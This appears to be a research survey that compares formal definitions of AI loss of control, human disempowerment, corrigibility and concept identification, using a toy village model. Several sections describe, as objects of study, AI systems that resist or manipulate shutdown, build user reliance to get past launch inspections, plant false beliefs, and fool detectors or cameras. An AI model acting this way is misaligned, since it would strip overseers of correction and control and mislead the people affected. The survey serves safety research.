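V(s, g) is the chance that the person achieves goal g, given a model of how they and everyone else behave. The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has. Someone who can choose any one of k outcomes and be certain of getting it has log₂ k bits of power.

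Squaring the chances gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses. The first decides whether a house is red or blue, and the second whether it is green or yellow. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the colour shows which toss they chose. But they can get any particular colour with a chance of only ½, so X = 4 × (½)² = 1 and W is 0.

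This comparison of the measures in the village treats the villagers as a single voter and assumes that the machine in C always builds a well. Heitzig and Potham require every course of events to achieve at least one goal, so the possible goals for the year are a well, a school and an empty village.

| State | Empowerment | POWER if the machine waits | Heitzig and Potham's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 1 bit | ⅔ | 1 bit |
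| B, disaster | 1 bit | ⅔ | 1 bit |
| C, dependence | 0 bits | ½ | 0 bits |
| D, empty | undefined | ½ | 0 bits |

All three measures detect comfortable dependence, however the designers value a year in C. None of them scores extinction lower than C, and the 80 deaths in B don't affect any of the three scores.

The objective for a whole population makes the treatment of the dead more important. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the AI's reward at each step is

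−(sum of 1/X over all people)^1.1

Every person makes this number more negative, so if the designers removed the dead from the list, killing everyone in the village would earn a reward of 0, the highest possible. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using a fixed list of people, but the dead then count the same as the dependent. Setting X to 0 for a dead person would make the penalty infinite, and every policy would score equally badly if anyone might die of old age. The model therefore needs a separate rule for extinction.

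Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, a simulated robot that received no reward for helping with that goal learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also work out how such an AI would behave in other simple situations. It would avoid offering so many options that people made mistakes, and it would ask for confirmation before obeying some commands. It would usually let people pause it but not destroy it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to achieve. Human power in this sense is therefore compatible with manipulation. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

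### A machine that can only talk

In the village, people lose control in a single step. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a gradual loss of control to an AI that can only give advice. In one example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later they can't find the way alone.

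The model has a variable ε (epsilon) for the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the AI recommends with probability ε and what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Reliance then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. A flattering message might have a high η.

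Oberman defines human power as what a person can guarantee:

W = max over the person's strategies, min over the AI's messages, of the person's value

He calculates this for every possible set of preferences, with ε held fixed. He avoids averaging over goals because critics, including Thorstad, object that the power-seeking theorems depend heavily on such averages. He chose the worst case to follow the republican idea that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

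This standard is severe when a machine can act directly. In A, the machine can clear the village however people vote, so the villagers are guaranteed a true value of only 0.8, although they get 8 if it waits. In C, they are guaranteed 7 or 1, depending on what a year there is worth, because the machine has no further moves. Measured by the true reward, people are therefore guaranteed more after the machine seizes control.

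To measure the loss, Oberman starts with what the person could have attained alone at the beginning and subtracts what they can expect to attain now. The difference has three parts:

- the displacement term, which is the harm from having been steered into a worse situation
- the channel term, which is the further loss in what they can guarantee from there
- a credit, subtracted from the total, if the AI is doing better by them than the worst case.

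Oberman proves that if the AI can recommend anything the person could do, a higher ε never raises the person's guarantee, whatever their preferences. When each round is worth between 0 and 1, the channel term is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 5 out of a possible 10, so even a small influence can allow a large loss over time.

Whether the AI has a reason to increase ε depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's example, the AI's reward is people's approval, and people who rely on it approve of it more. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by at most 0.01 in every later round. With γ = 0.95, the first such message in a 15-round session gains about 0.097 in later rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 it loses. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, so the best policy is to start building reliance. With no limit on the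 number of rounds, the AI would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice.

A safety check at launch can miss this entirely. Suppose inspectors confirm that ε is 0 and that no message can shift the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. The second condition always holds, because advice can affect only the behaviour that follows it. The first holds on the day of the inspection, but the AI's messages then raise ε. Oberman proves that, for an AI that looks far enough ahead, no bound on the loss based only on the initial ε can rule out a nearly total loss.

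He considers two safeguards that work better. A cap on ε that the AI can't change limits the channel term, and wiping the AI's memory often enough (every 15 rounds is enough in the example) removes its reason to build reliance. Neither safeguard repairs damage already done. Suppose a machine that can only talk advises the villagers every year to enter C permanently, and a cap keeps the chance that they comply at 5% a year. The chance that they are still in A after 100 years is 0.6%.

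The AI might also recommend only what the person would have done anyway. Nothing goes wrong in that case, but the guarantee still falls as ε rises, because the person couldn't resist if the AI changed its behaviour.

This analysis is theoretical and assumes an AI that maximises approval perfectly, and the numbers are illustrative. The model leaves out changes in what people want, the decline of unused skills, and people who use advice to make their own plans. The conclusion about launch checks still seems robust, since it requires only that the AI can affect the quantity the inspectors measured.

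### Keeping control without controlling the AI

Most writing on AI and loss of control is about losing control of the AI itself. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people should care more about whether they can still do what they want. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This has four requirements:

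- People can set goals and later change them.
- They have a working control loop, which means they can observe the situation, decide what to do and act.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the various parts of their system are compatible.

In C, people can still set a goal by voting, but they can't act on the result, so the control loop fails. The machine would feed them however they voted, so their food supply isn't evidence of control.

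Suppose instead that in C the off switch doesn't work, but the machine builds whatever people vote for. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the villagers can control what they build without controlling the machine. Their empowerment is 1 bit, which also indicates control. But if the machine could start ignoring the vote, they would have no guarantee of getting the school they want under Oberman's worst-case measure. The definitions therefore differ on whether people have control when that control depends on a machine continuing to cooperate.

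Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it. They say AI far below superintelligence can already cause such losses. Their definition therefore covers many ordinary failures, and anyone using it to define a catastrophe would also have to specify how much control people lose and for how long.

### When a loss of power is permanent

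A loss is permanent if people have no strategy that offers more than a small chance of recovery. More precisely, a group G that once had at least k bits of power has permanently lost it in state s if, for every strategy π that G could carry out,

P(G regains at least k bits and keeps them for T years | s, π) ≤ q

The modeller chooses the group, the amount of power k, the duration T and the small chance q. Without T, a machine could restore the vote for one year in every century and never count as having taken it away permanently.

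With k at 1 bit, C is a permanent loss for any q, because no vote leads out of it. If C had a single 1% chance of escape, the loss would be permanent with q at 5% but not with q at 0.5%. A 1% chance every year adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that, so the loss wouldn't be permanent by this definition, though many people would die before it ended. A modeller could account for those people by adding a deadline for escape.

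A strategy counts as one people "could carry out" only if they can do so with the information they actually have. Suppose a 20-digit code reactivates the off switch and nobody knows it. The strategy "type the correct code" formally exists and always works, but people can only guess the code. The modeller must also specify how the machine behaves, since people may be able to regain control under its usual policy but not under its worst one.

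D meets the condition automatically because the dead have no strategies, so none could succeed. This is convenient, but the condition doesn't distinguish extinction (D) from dependence (C), which also meets it.

### Whose power counts

The comparison above treated 100 villagers as one voter, which hides how little power each villager has. Suppose each villager is equally likely to want a well or a school, and a coin toss settles ties. Any one villager then gets their way about 54% of the time. The village as a whole has 1 bit of empowerment, while each villager has about 0.005 bits.

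Heitzig and Potham's measure is based on individuals, and a lower sum of 1/X is better. It ranks the possible arrangements for a single year's project in a surprising order.

| Who decides | Sum of 1/X for the 100 villagers |
|---|---|
| The machine, which always builds a well | 100 |
| Everyone, by majority vote | 172 |
| One villager, as mayor | 199 |
| The machine, by tossing a coin | 200 |

A predictable machine scores higher than democracy because the measure rewards certainty, and anyone who wants a well is certain to get one. The measure therefore counts comfortable dependence as an improvement, although the same formula detected this dependence when the villagers were treated as one voter. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention that also measuring the power of groups to achieve collective goals might remedy this.

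Heitzig and Potham's formula also protects individuals less as the population grows. Suppose each person has one private choice, worth 1 bit. With two people, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's choice. With 100 people, raising the other 99 by about 0.015 bits each is enough to make up for it. These figures assume that ξ (xi), a parameter that strengthens the protection, is 1. To rule out the trade entirely, ξ would have to be at least 6.6 for 100 people and about 33 for eight billion.

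Chin and colleagues say that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If the machine obeys the mayor forever and ignores everyone else, all 100 villagers still have power as a group G, because they could get a school if all of them, including the mayor, wanted one. But if G is only the 99 villagers other than the mayor, its loss of power is permanent.

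## Loss of control as an AI that cannot be stopped or corrected

"Loss of control", as policymakers usually use the term, involves a relation between people and a particular AI. Measures of human power leave this relation out, because people may still get what they vote for after they can no longer stop the AI that provides it. Researchers who study the relation ask whether anyone could switch the AI off, change what it does or reverse its effects.

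### An AI that humanity couldn't stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people living at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Changing its direction doesn't count as stopping it.

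The second condition excludes an AI that people could stop but can't agree to stop. The definition doesn't require the AI to be a single machine, so it could be many competing programs with different owners.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" if it would create conditions that the human species can't survive. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, an AI with goals that people don't share. A prepotent AI that kept everyone alive in misery forever would not be misaligned in this sense. They use survival as the criterion because people can agree on it more easily than on what benefits humanity.

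These definitions are verbal, and only the way the categories nest is mathematical. Every misaligned prepotent AI is prepotent, and every prepotent AI is "transformative", meaning it meets the first condition whether or not people can stop it. There is no unit for comparing an AI's effects with those of the industrial revolution, and the authors don't define "bring about". If one AI builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, they don't say whether the first AI brought this about. They also set aside cases in which humanity dies out even though it could have saved itself at every point.

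One argument linking prepotence to extinction starts from human fragility. People need oxygen, liquid water, food, air and water free of poisons, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth would therefore kill everyone, and a prepotent AI would move the Earth into a new state that nobody could reverse. Without a deliberate effort to make the AI safe, that state would probably be deadly. Each condition may be unlikely to fail, but the failure of any one would be enough to kill everyone. If seven conditions each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 52%.

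This claim depends heavily on the word "most", as do theorems that count goals. Nobody would build an AI by picking one at random from all possible AIs, and its makers would have a reason to preserve oxygen because they need it too. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough.

Under the global map, where the 100 villagers are all of humanity, the machine in C is unstoppable. Whether it is prepotent also depends on how much it has changed the Earth, which the four states don't include.

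### A button the machine should neither avoid nor seek

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe the kind of machine that people could correct. A "corrigible" machine meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
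4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The third condition matters for C, where the off switch does not work. If a storm had broken the switch, a corrigible machine would repair it or tell the villagers, so C would probably not last.

Soares and his co-authors study part of this with a mathematical model that has three steps. The machine acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the machine acts again. They look for a utility function that makes the machine shut down when the button is pressed and otherwise do its normal task. The function must also give the machine no reason to prevent or cause the press, or to build other machines that ignore shutdown commands.

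The simplest attempt gives the machine its normal task score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The paper proves that c can be too low or too high. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The machine could give up 1 point of task value to either cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

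| Machine's first action | Expected score | Best if c is |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 5 + 0.5c | between 7.75 and 10.25 |
| Make a press less likely | 8.1 + 0.1c | below 7.75 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.9 + 0.9c | above 10.25 |

Setting c to 10, the most that the task could earn, makes the machine indifferent to the button, so it won't give up anything to influence the button. But an indifferent machine might not protect equipment that it uses only for shutting down, and it might build machines that can't be shut down. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. They also assumed that somebody had already defined safe shutdown, an assumption they call unrealistic.

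### When a working switch protects people

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, judge a machine by its behaviour and the results instead of its incentives. Their diagram of a shutdown problem is a chain in which each variable can affect the later ones:

machine's first decision → person's request → machine's second decision → shutdown or not → person's utility

In Carey and Everitt's example, the machine is a chatbot and the user is equally likely to enjoy talking to it or not. The user gets +1 from continuing a conversation they enjoy, −1 from continuing one they don't, and 0 if the bot shuts down. The bot first chooses whether to leave the user alone or manipulate them into making the opposite request. It then either obeys the request or does the reverse.

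| What the bot does | If the user enjoys it | If the user doesn't | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | continues, +1 | shuts down, 0 | +½ |
| Manipulates and obeys | shuts down, 0 | continues, −1 | −½ |
| Manipulates and does the reverse | continues, +1 | shuts down, 0 | +½ |
| Leaves the user alone and does the reverse | shuts down, 0 | continues, −1 | −½ |

The bot in the second row obeys every request, but the requests are the wrong ones. Carey and Everitt therefore define three conditions:

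- **Obedience:** if the person requested shutdown, the machine and any agents it had created would certainly shut down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request, S = 0 is shutdown, and "do" means that the request is imposed from outside the model.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would be better off on average if the machine stopped.
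- **Caution:** if the machine did stop, the person's average utility would be at least 0, a neutral level that the modeller chooses.

A machine is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a machine leaves people with an average utility of at least 0. The person asks the machine to stop whenever stopping would be better, and it obeys, so it continues only when continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore no worse on average than always stopping, which has an average utility of at least 0 because the machine is cautious.

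Vigilance covers a machine that obeys its off switch but has arranged that nobody wants to use it. If the machine has instead made itself indispensable, so that people are afraid to turn it off, the relevant condition is caution.

The village example shows why all three conditions are needed. Suppose that a year without the machine has a true reward of 0.6 and the neutral level is 0.5. The machine has two new options, Persuade and Entangle. Both leave the switch working and give a true reward of 0.1 a year while the machine runs. Persuade makes the villagers stop wanting to press the switch, while Entangle changes the village so that everyone would starve if they pressed it.

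| First action | Reward if the machine runs | Reward if it stops | Obedient? | Villagers vigilant? | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seize, leading to C | 0.7 or 0.1 | 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
| Persuade | 0.1 | 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| Entangle | 0.1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Clear, leading to D | 0 | 0 | yes, if the switch still works | yes, by default | no |

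In the last row, nobody is left in D to press the switch, but the machine still counts as obedient because it would stop if somebody pressed it. Vigilance holds by default because stopping the machine would no longer help anyone. Only caution excludes extinction here, and only because the neutral level is above 0. If a modeller set the neutral level at the value of an empty village, the machine would count as shutdown instructable.

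The same problem affects Carey and Everitt's definition of "non-obstruction". A machine is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as they would if it shut down, even after a change in their values or behaviour. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every such change that preserves vigilance. They note that the definition allows a machine to make itself indispensable. It also allows Clear, because it considers shutting the machine down only after its first action, when everyone is already dead.

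Even the full set of conditions guarantees only an average, so it can permit some risk of extinction, as can a cut-off on average true reward. Carey and Everitt assume that utilities already reflect any aversion to risk, so a modeller who finds that risk unacceptable has to give extinction a lower utility.

Two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, also require knowledge of what people really value. Designers who had that knowledge could build a machine to pursue those values directly and would have much less need for a switch. The definition is therefore more useful for judging other methods than for building a machine.

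### Definitions in current use

Policy documents use shorter definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the previous year's edition required "no clear path to regaining control". That paper also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

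*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase about having no clear path and includes two forms of loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. In the passive form, people cede control. For example, they might hand over important decisions because they trust the AI or face pressure from competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for them to oversee.

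Loss of control is active when the machine seizes control in the village. Passive loss of control is harder to identify in the model because the switch may still work. State A could include both a village whose people check every decision the machine makes and one whose people no longer understand any of its decisions.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, exclude the passive form. They take the developer's point of view and define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour. Their definition builds on a distinction between four kinds of control:

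| Kind of control | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | follows orders literally |
| Implicit | interprets orders with common sense |
| Intention-based | works out what people meant and does that |
| Delegated | does what it thinks people would approve of, without waiting for orders |

The paper defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. It excludes explicit control because following orders literally can be unsafe, and delegated control because the AI no longer waits for orders. It focuses on AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions.

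Whether control has been lost in the village example depends on whose control is meant. Suppose the villagers' switch doesn't work, so the 100 villagers can do nothing, but the developers have another switch that works. The developers haven't lost control, so the machine isn't outside "anyone's" control either. Or suppose the developers order the machine to kill all the villagers, and it does exactly what they predicted and wanted. This would be extinction without loss of control.

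### How long the loss must last

Only some of these definitions address duration. Prepotence requires that people can't stop or reverse the change. Obedience concerns a single request, so a machine that ignores a shutdown request today and obeys one tomorrow still fails today's test. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer relationship as a series of separate shutdown problems. A permanent loss of control would then be a failure in every later problem.

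The 2026 safety report's definition covers both permanent loss of control and loss of control that people could reverse, but only at extreme cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates the two and bases its incident response plans on the difference. If regaining control is impossible, the situation is locked in indefinitely, but it need not involve extinction. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, someone still has to decide how much cost counts as extreme.

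Whether there is "no clear path" to regaining control depends partly on what people know. If nobody knows the 20-digit code that would revive the switch in C, there is no clear path, but regaining control isn't strictly impossible. It would be extremely costly, since trying one code a second would take up to about three trillion years. If somebody then found the code written down, the loss would turn out never to have been permanent.

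Uuk and colleagues use a definition with no minimum duration, but they focus on power-seeking AI because they consider its consequences the most severe and irreversible. They also describe an earlier scheme that grades cases by severity and persistence. A "deviation" is low on both, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but doesn't persist, and a "strict" one is severe and persistent.

Three versions of C show the difference. In each, the developers are among the villagers and have no other means of control. The machine's effects are large enough for it to count as prepotent if nobody can stop them.

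| Definition | The switch is dead forever | An unknown code would revive it | It will work again next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepotent AI | yes | yes, unless guessing the code counts as an ability | no |
| Disobedience to a shutdown request | yes | yes | yes, for now |
| No clear path to regaining control | yes | yes | no |
| Regaining control extremely costly or impossible | yes, impossible | yes, extremely costly | no, unless the year's wait is very costly |
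| Developers unable to predict or steer | yes, if they can't predict the machine either | the same | the same, for now |

In D, nobody can regain control, so the loss is permanent even if the switch still works.

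## Identifying people in a model that has no variable for them

Each state of the village comes with a description in words, such as "100 people". The definitions so far use those words to count the dead, value a year or determine who can vote. A capable machine probably wouldn't describe the village that way. Its model might consist of the positions of particles, the brightness of pixels or the activity inside a neural network, with no variable for "person". An interpretation map can still send some arrangements of particles to "everyone is dead", but someone has to work out which ones.

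### When a coarse description is faithful

Let τ (tau) be a function that turns a detailed state, such as a list of particle positions, into a coarse one, such as a number of people. The coarse description is faithful if it doesn't matter whether one steps forward first or simplifies first:

τ(next detailed state) = the coarse model's next state, starting from τ(present detailed state)

This has to hold for every detailed state and every action. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute.

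*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an exact definition of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. In these models, an action sets some variables to chosen values. In one example, 99 voters respond to two advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33 and records only which side won. This works if the advertisements are the only thing anyone can change. If someone could also change a single voter's vote, it isn't clear which action in the coarse model would correspond to that change. Whether a coarse model is faithful therefore depends on what people or machines can change.

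Beckers and Halpern also warn against adding up variables when the same total can lead to different outcomes, as can happen in the village example.

### One hundred heaters

Suppose the machine measures the population by counting objects at body temperature. The count is right in all four states: 100 in A and C, 20 in B and 0 in D. The machine then gets a new action, Swap, which replaces the 100 people with 100 heaters set to 37°C and so leaves the count at 100.

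| Warm bodies | 100 people | 100 heaters |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 |
| A year later, if food deliveries continue | 100 | 100 |
| A year later, if food deliveries stop | 0 | 100 |

Both villages start in the same coarse state. If the food stops, one count falls to 0 and the other stays at 100, so no rule based on the count alone can predict both. The commuting condition fails, which shows that the count lacks information needed to predict what happens.

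But if nobody can stop the food, and no other action separates people from heaters, the condition holds. The count is then an accurate count of warm bodies, including heaters, rather than of people. A function that sends every detailed state to a single coarse state called "village" also satisfies the condition perfectly. The condition tests whether the current coarse state is enough to predict later coarse states, so a description can pass without being about people.

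The mistake matters once the designers use the count in a rule. Suppose they forbid any action that takes the count below 50. This rules out Clear but not Swap. If the heaters need no land and cost 0.1 a year in electricity, output after the swap is 2.9 a year, and swapping is worth 1 + 0.9 × 29 = 27.1. That is more than the 19 for seizing control, so the best permitted policy is to replace each person with a heater. Its true value is 0.8, the same as clearing the village.

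### Descriptions that are nearly right

Scientific descriptions are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that researchers can identify from a grid of wind speeds and sea temperatures. An earlier study learned a coarse model from such data. One of the model's states matched what people call El Niño, but the model's predictions were only approximately right.

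We can reach the coarse state by stepping first and then simplifying, or by simplifying first and then stepping. The error is the largest difference between the two results over all actions and background conditions. If it is at most α (alpha), the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction. In the village, a coarse model in which everyone dies when the food stops is off by 100 in the case of the heaters, so α is 100.

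The worst-case error can be too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry that one corner will be scorching and the rest frozen, even though such a room could average 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each detailed way of carrying out a coarse action by its probability. If a count of 100 means people 99.9% of the time and heaters 0.1% of the time, the average error when the food stops is only 0.1.

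That is reasonable for a room where a fan mixes the air, but not for one where a machine chooses how to keep the count at 100 and can do so more easily with heaters than with people. This is because the weights describe how things usually happen, and the machine's choice changes how they happen.

The size of the error also depends on what the modeller chooses to measure. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice open, because one researcher may care about a person's height and another about their gender. If a modeller gave no weight to whether the warm bodies were alive, they would find no error in counting heaters as people.

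### Living things as patterns of cells

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each "alive" or "dead". At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. "Alive" is only a name for one of a cell's two values, and the rules contain no term for an organism or an object.

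The rules of the Game of Life refer only to cells, but patterns that behave like objects still appear. The best known is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine observers in such a world who see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of objects. If a glider is at (4, 10) at step 30, the observers expect it at (5, 11) at step 34. Running all the cells forward and then looking for the glider gives the same answer, so the coarse description commutes with the cell rules. It no longer commutes if the glider hits something. The cells still follow exact rules, but the observers can say only that the area has become "active" and will grow and shrink at random.

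Suppose the living things in Conway's Game of Life are gliders, and extinction means that none are left. Counting live cells wouldn't show whether extinction had happened. A glider always has five live cells, but five live cells scattered far apart would all be dead one step later, because none of them has a live neighbour. A grid could also hold thousands of live cells and no gliders if it contained only well-separated squares of four live cells, which never change. A program could find gliders by searching the grid for each of their 16 forms (four shapes for each of four directions), but nobody can write such a list for people.

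A glider also changes which cells it is made of as it moves, and people move around and replace their matter as they eat and breathe. Such things are awkward to describe with what Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction, which sorts the detailed variables into fixed clusters and computes each coarse variable from its own cluster. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, a broader class called strong abstractions would always have this form. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples, so a coarse description can be faithful without giving each coarse variable its own cluster.

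### Translating a goal into a new model

A machine that learns may replace its model of the world after someone has defined its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, a machine has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the new model.

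His solution is to translate each new state into old ones and give it their value. The two models have the same actions and the same sensor readings. A program looks for a function f from new states to old states and a function g in the other direction, both of which can give probabilities instead of a single answer. It starts with random functions and adjusts them to reduce two kinds of error:

- Errors about actions: translating a new state with f, predicting an action's result in the old model and translating back with g should give the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse.
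- Errors about sensors: a state and its translation should predict the same readings.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

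He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also has a weakness because he requires it to use only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. Suppose the machine's sensor counts warm bodies, and its old model of the village has only the states A and D, with Swap changing nothing. The machine then learns that the count is 100 both in A, where there are people, and in a new state H, where there are heaters. The procedure translates H as A, because D would predict a count of 0. A village of heaters then gets the same true reward as an ordinary village, 0.8 a year.

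If the machine could also stop the food, H would no longer behave like A, and the match would be worse. But f would still have to turn H into some mixture of A and D, because the old model contains nothing else. There is no earlier decision about whether a heater counts as a person for f to translate, because whoever wrote the original goal never had to make one.

De Blanc considered defining goals by sensor readings, which would never need translating. He rejected this because readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the machine might manipulate them. His own procedure still uses readings to match states, so misleading readings can make it match the wrong states.

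### Getting a predictor to report what it represents

De Blanc's procedure requires two models that someone has written out in full, whereas Christiano and colleagues consider a model that nobody can read. In their example, a machine protects a diamond in a vault full of complicated equipment. A neural network predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the machine carries out the plan with the best video. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good.

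If the network correctly predicts a video from a camera that someone has tampered with, the tampering presumably appears somewhere in its calculations. The researchers therefore want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the network's internal variables. People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would match all of those answers:

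- The direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond and reports what they indicate.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

Suppose a machine has replaced all 100 villagers with heaters and put false pictures on the cameras, and its designers ask how many villagers are alive. The direct translator answers 0, based on what the machine's model represents, while the human simulator answers 100, as a person watching the cameras would. We could define an extinction-level state as one for which the direct translator answers 0, but the training examples don't determine which reporter the designers get.

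Penalising complexity during training may not favour the direct translator, even though it doesn't have to imitate human reasoning. In the Game of Life, a direct translator has to store the whole pattern of cells for every object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The rules that observers use to predict objects grow more slowly, so imitating the observers is simpler if the objects are large enough. Similarly, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to become more complex as the network's variables change from describing solid objects to describing molecules, atoms and fields.

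Designers could also look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose plans with a certain feature have a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People who don't know what the feature does consider the two explanations equally likely, so a human simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and almost never reports both. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such link between the answers. They could penalise the suspicious pattern, but Christiano and his co-authors describe how a reporter could adjust its answers to avoid it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters for more varied answers. A reporter can use the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to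 choose among stories people would find believable.

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of what a network "knows". They rely on informal signs, such as a feature of the network's computation that reliably tracks a fact and thereby improves its predictions. These signs are enough to recognise clear failures, but a definition of extinction based on what the network knows would be no more precise than the signs.

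### Whether a capable learner would acquire the concept anyway

An opposing view is that a capable learner will acquire the concept "people are dead" from data without anyone defining it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the words could refer to. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. *Asking without Telling* (2020) provides some evidence about people in particular. It found that two early language models, BERT and ELMo, distinguished names of people from other names, although it did not test whether the models could tell if anyone is alive.

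Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem that supports this view. Suppose either Monday's or Tuesday's camera footage alone would reveal whether everyone in the village died last year. Suppose also that a learner's internal variables explain everything the two days' footage has in common. Those variables must then determine whether everyone died, because both days' footage contains that information. The result holds for any learner that meets the condition, however strange its variables are.

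It guarantees that the information is present but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that two learners who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

The approximate version also guarantees little about rare events. Its bound on the remaining uncertainty is about 0.12 bits in the worked example, which uses coin flips. If extinction has a one-in-a-million chance, the total uncertainty about whether it happened is only about 0.00002 bits, so a learner with no information about extinction would satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits.

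Even so, a capable machine would very probably represent the difference between people and heaters, because it has to predict what happens when the food stops. It is harder to make the machine's goal depend on that difference, and to keep the goal accurate once the machine is trying to score well on it. Footage normally shows whether people have died, because death leaves traces everywhere. But a machine that scores better when the deaths go undetected has an incentive to remove those traces, and the theorem's assumption about Monday and Tuesday then fails.

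A detector's small errors also matter more when a machine searches through many plans. Suppose a learned detector wrongly reports "alive" for one in a million plans that kill everyone. Testing it on 10,000 plans that kill everyone would have only about a 1% chance of revealing an error. A machine that considered ten million of these plans would find about ten that the detector missed, and if those had the highest output, it would choose one. The detector resembles the agent whose values match human values everywhere except at a thin spike.

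A machine that gets better at finding plans that fool the detector may also get better at recognising dead people. This helps only if the detector improves along with the rest of the machine and remains accurate on the plans that the search selects. The theorems in *Natural Latents* concern learners that predict the same observations, and they don't cover a learner that chooses its actions to change what a detector reports.

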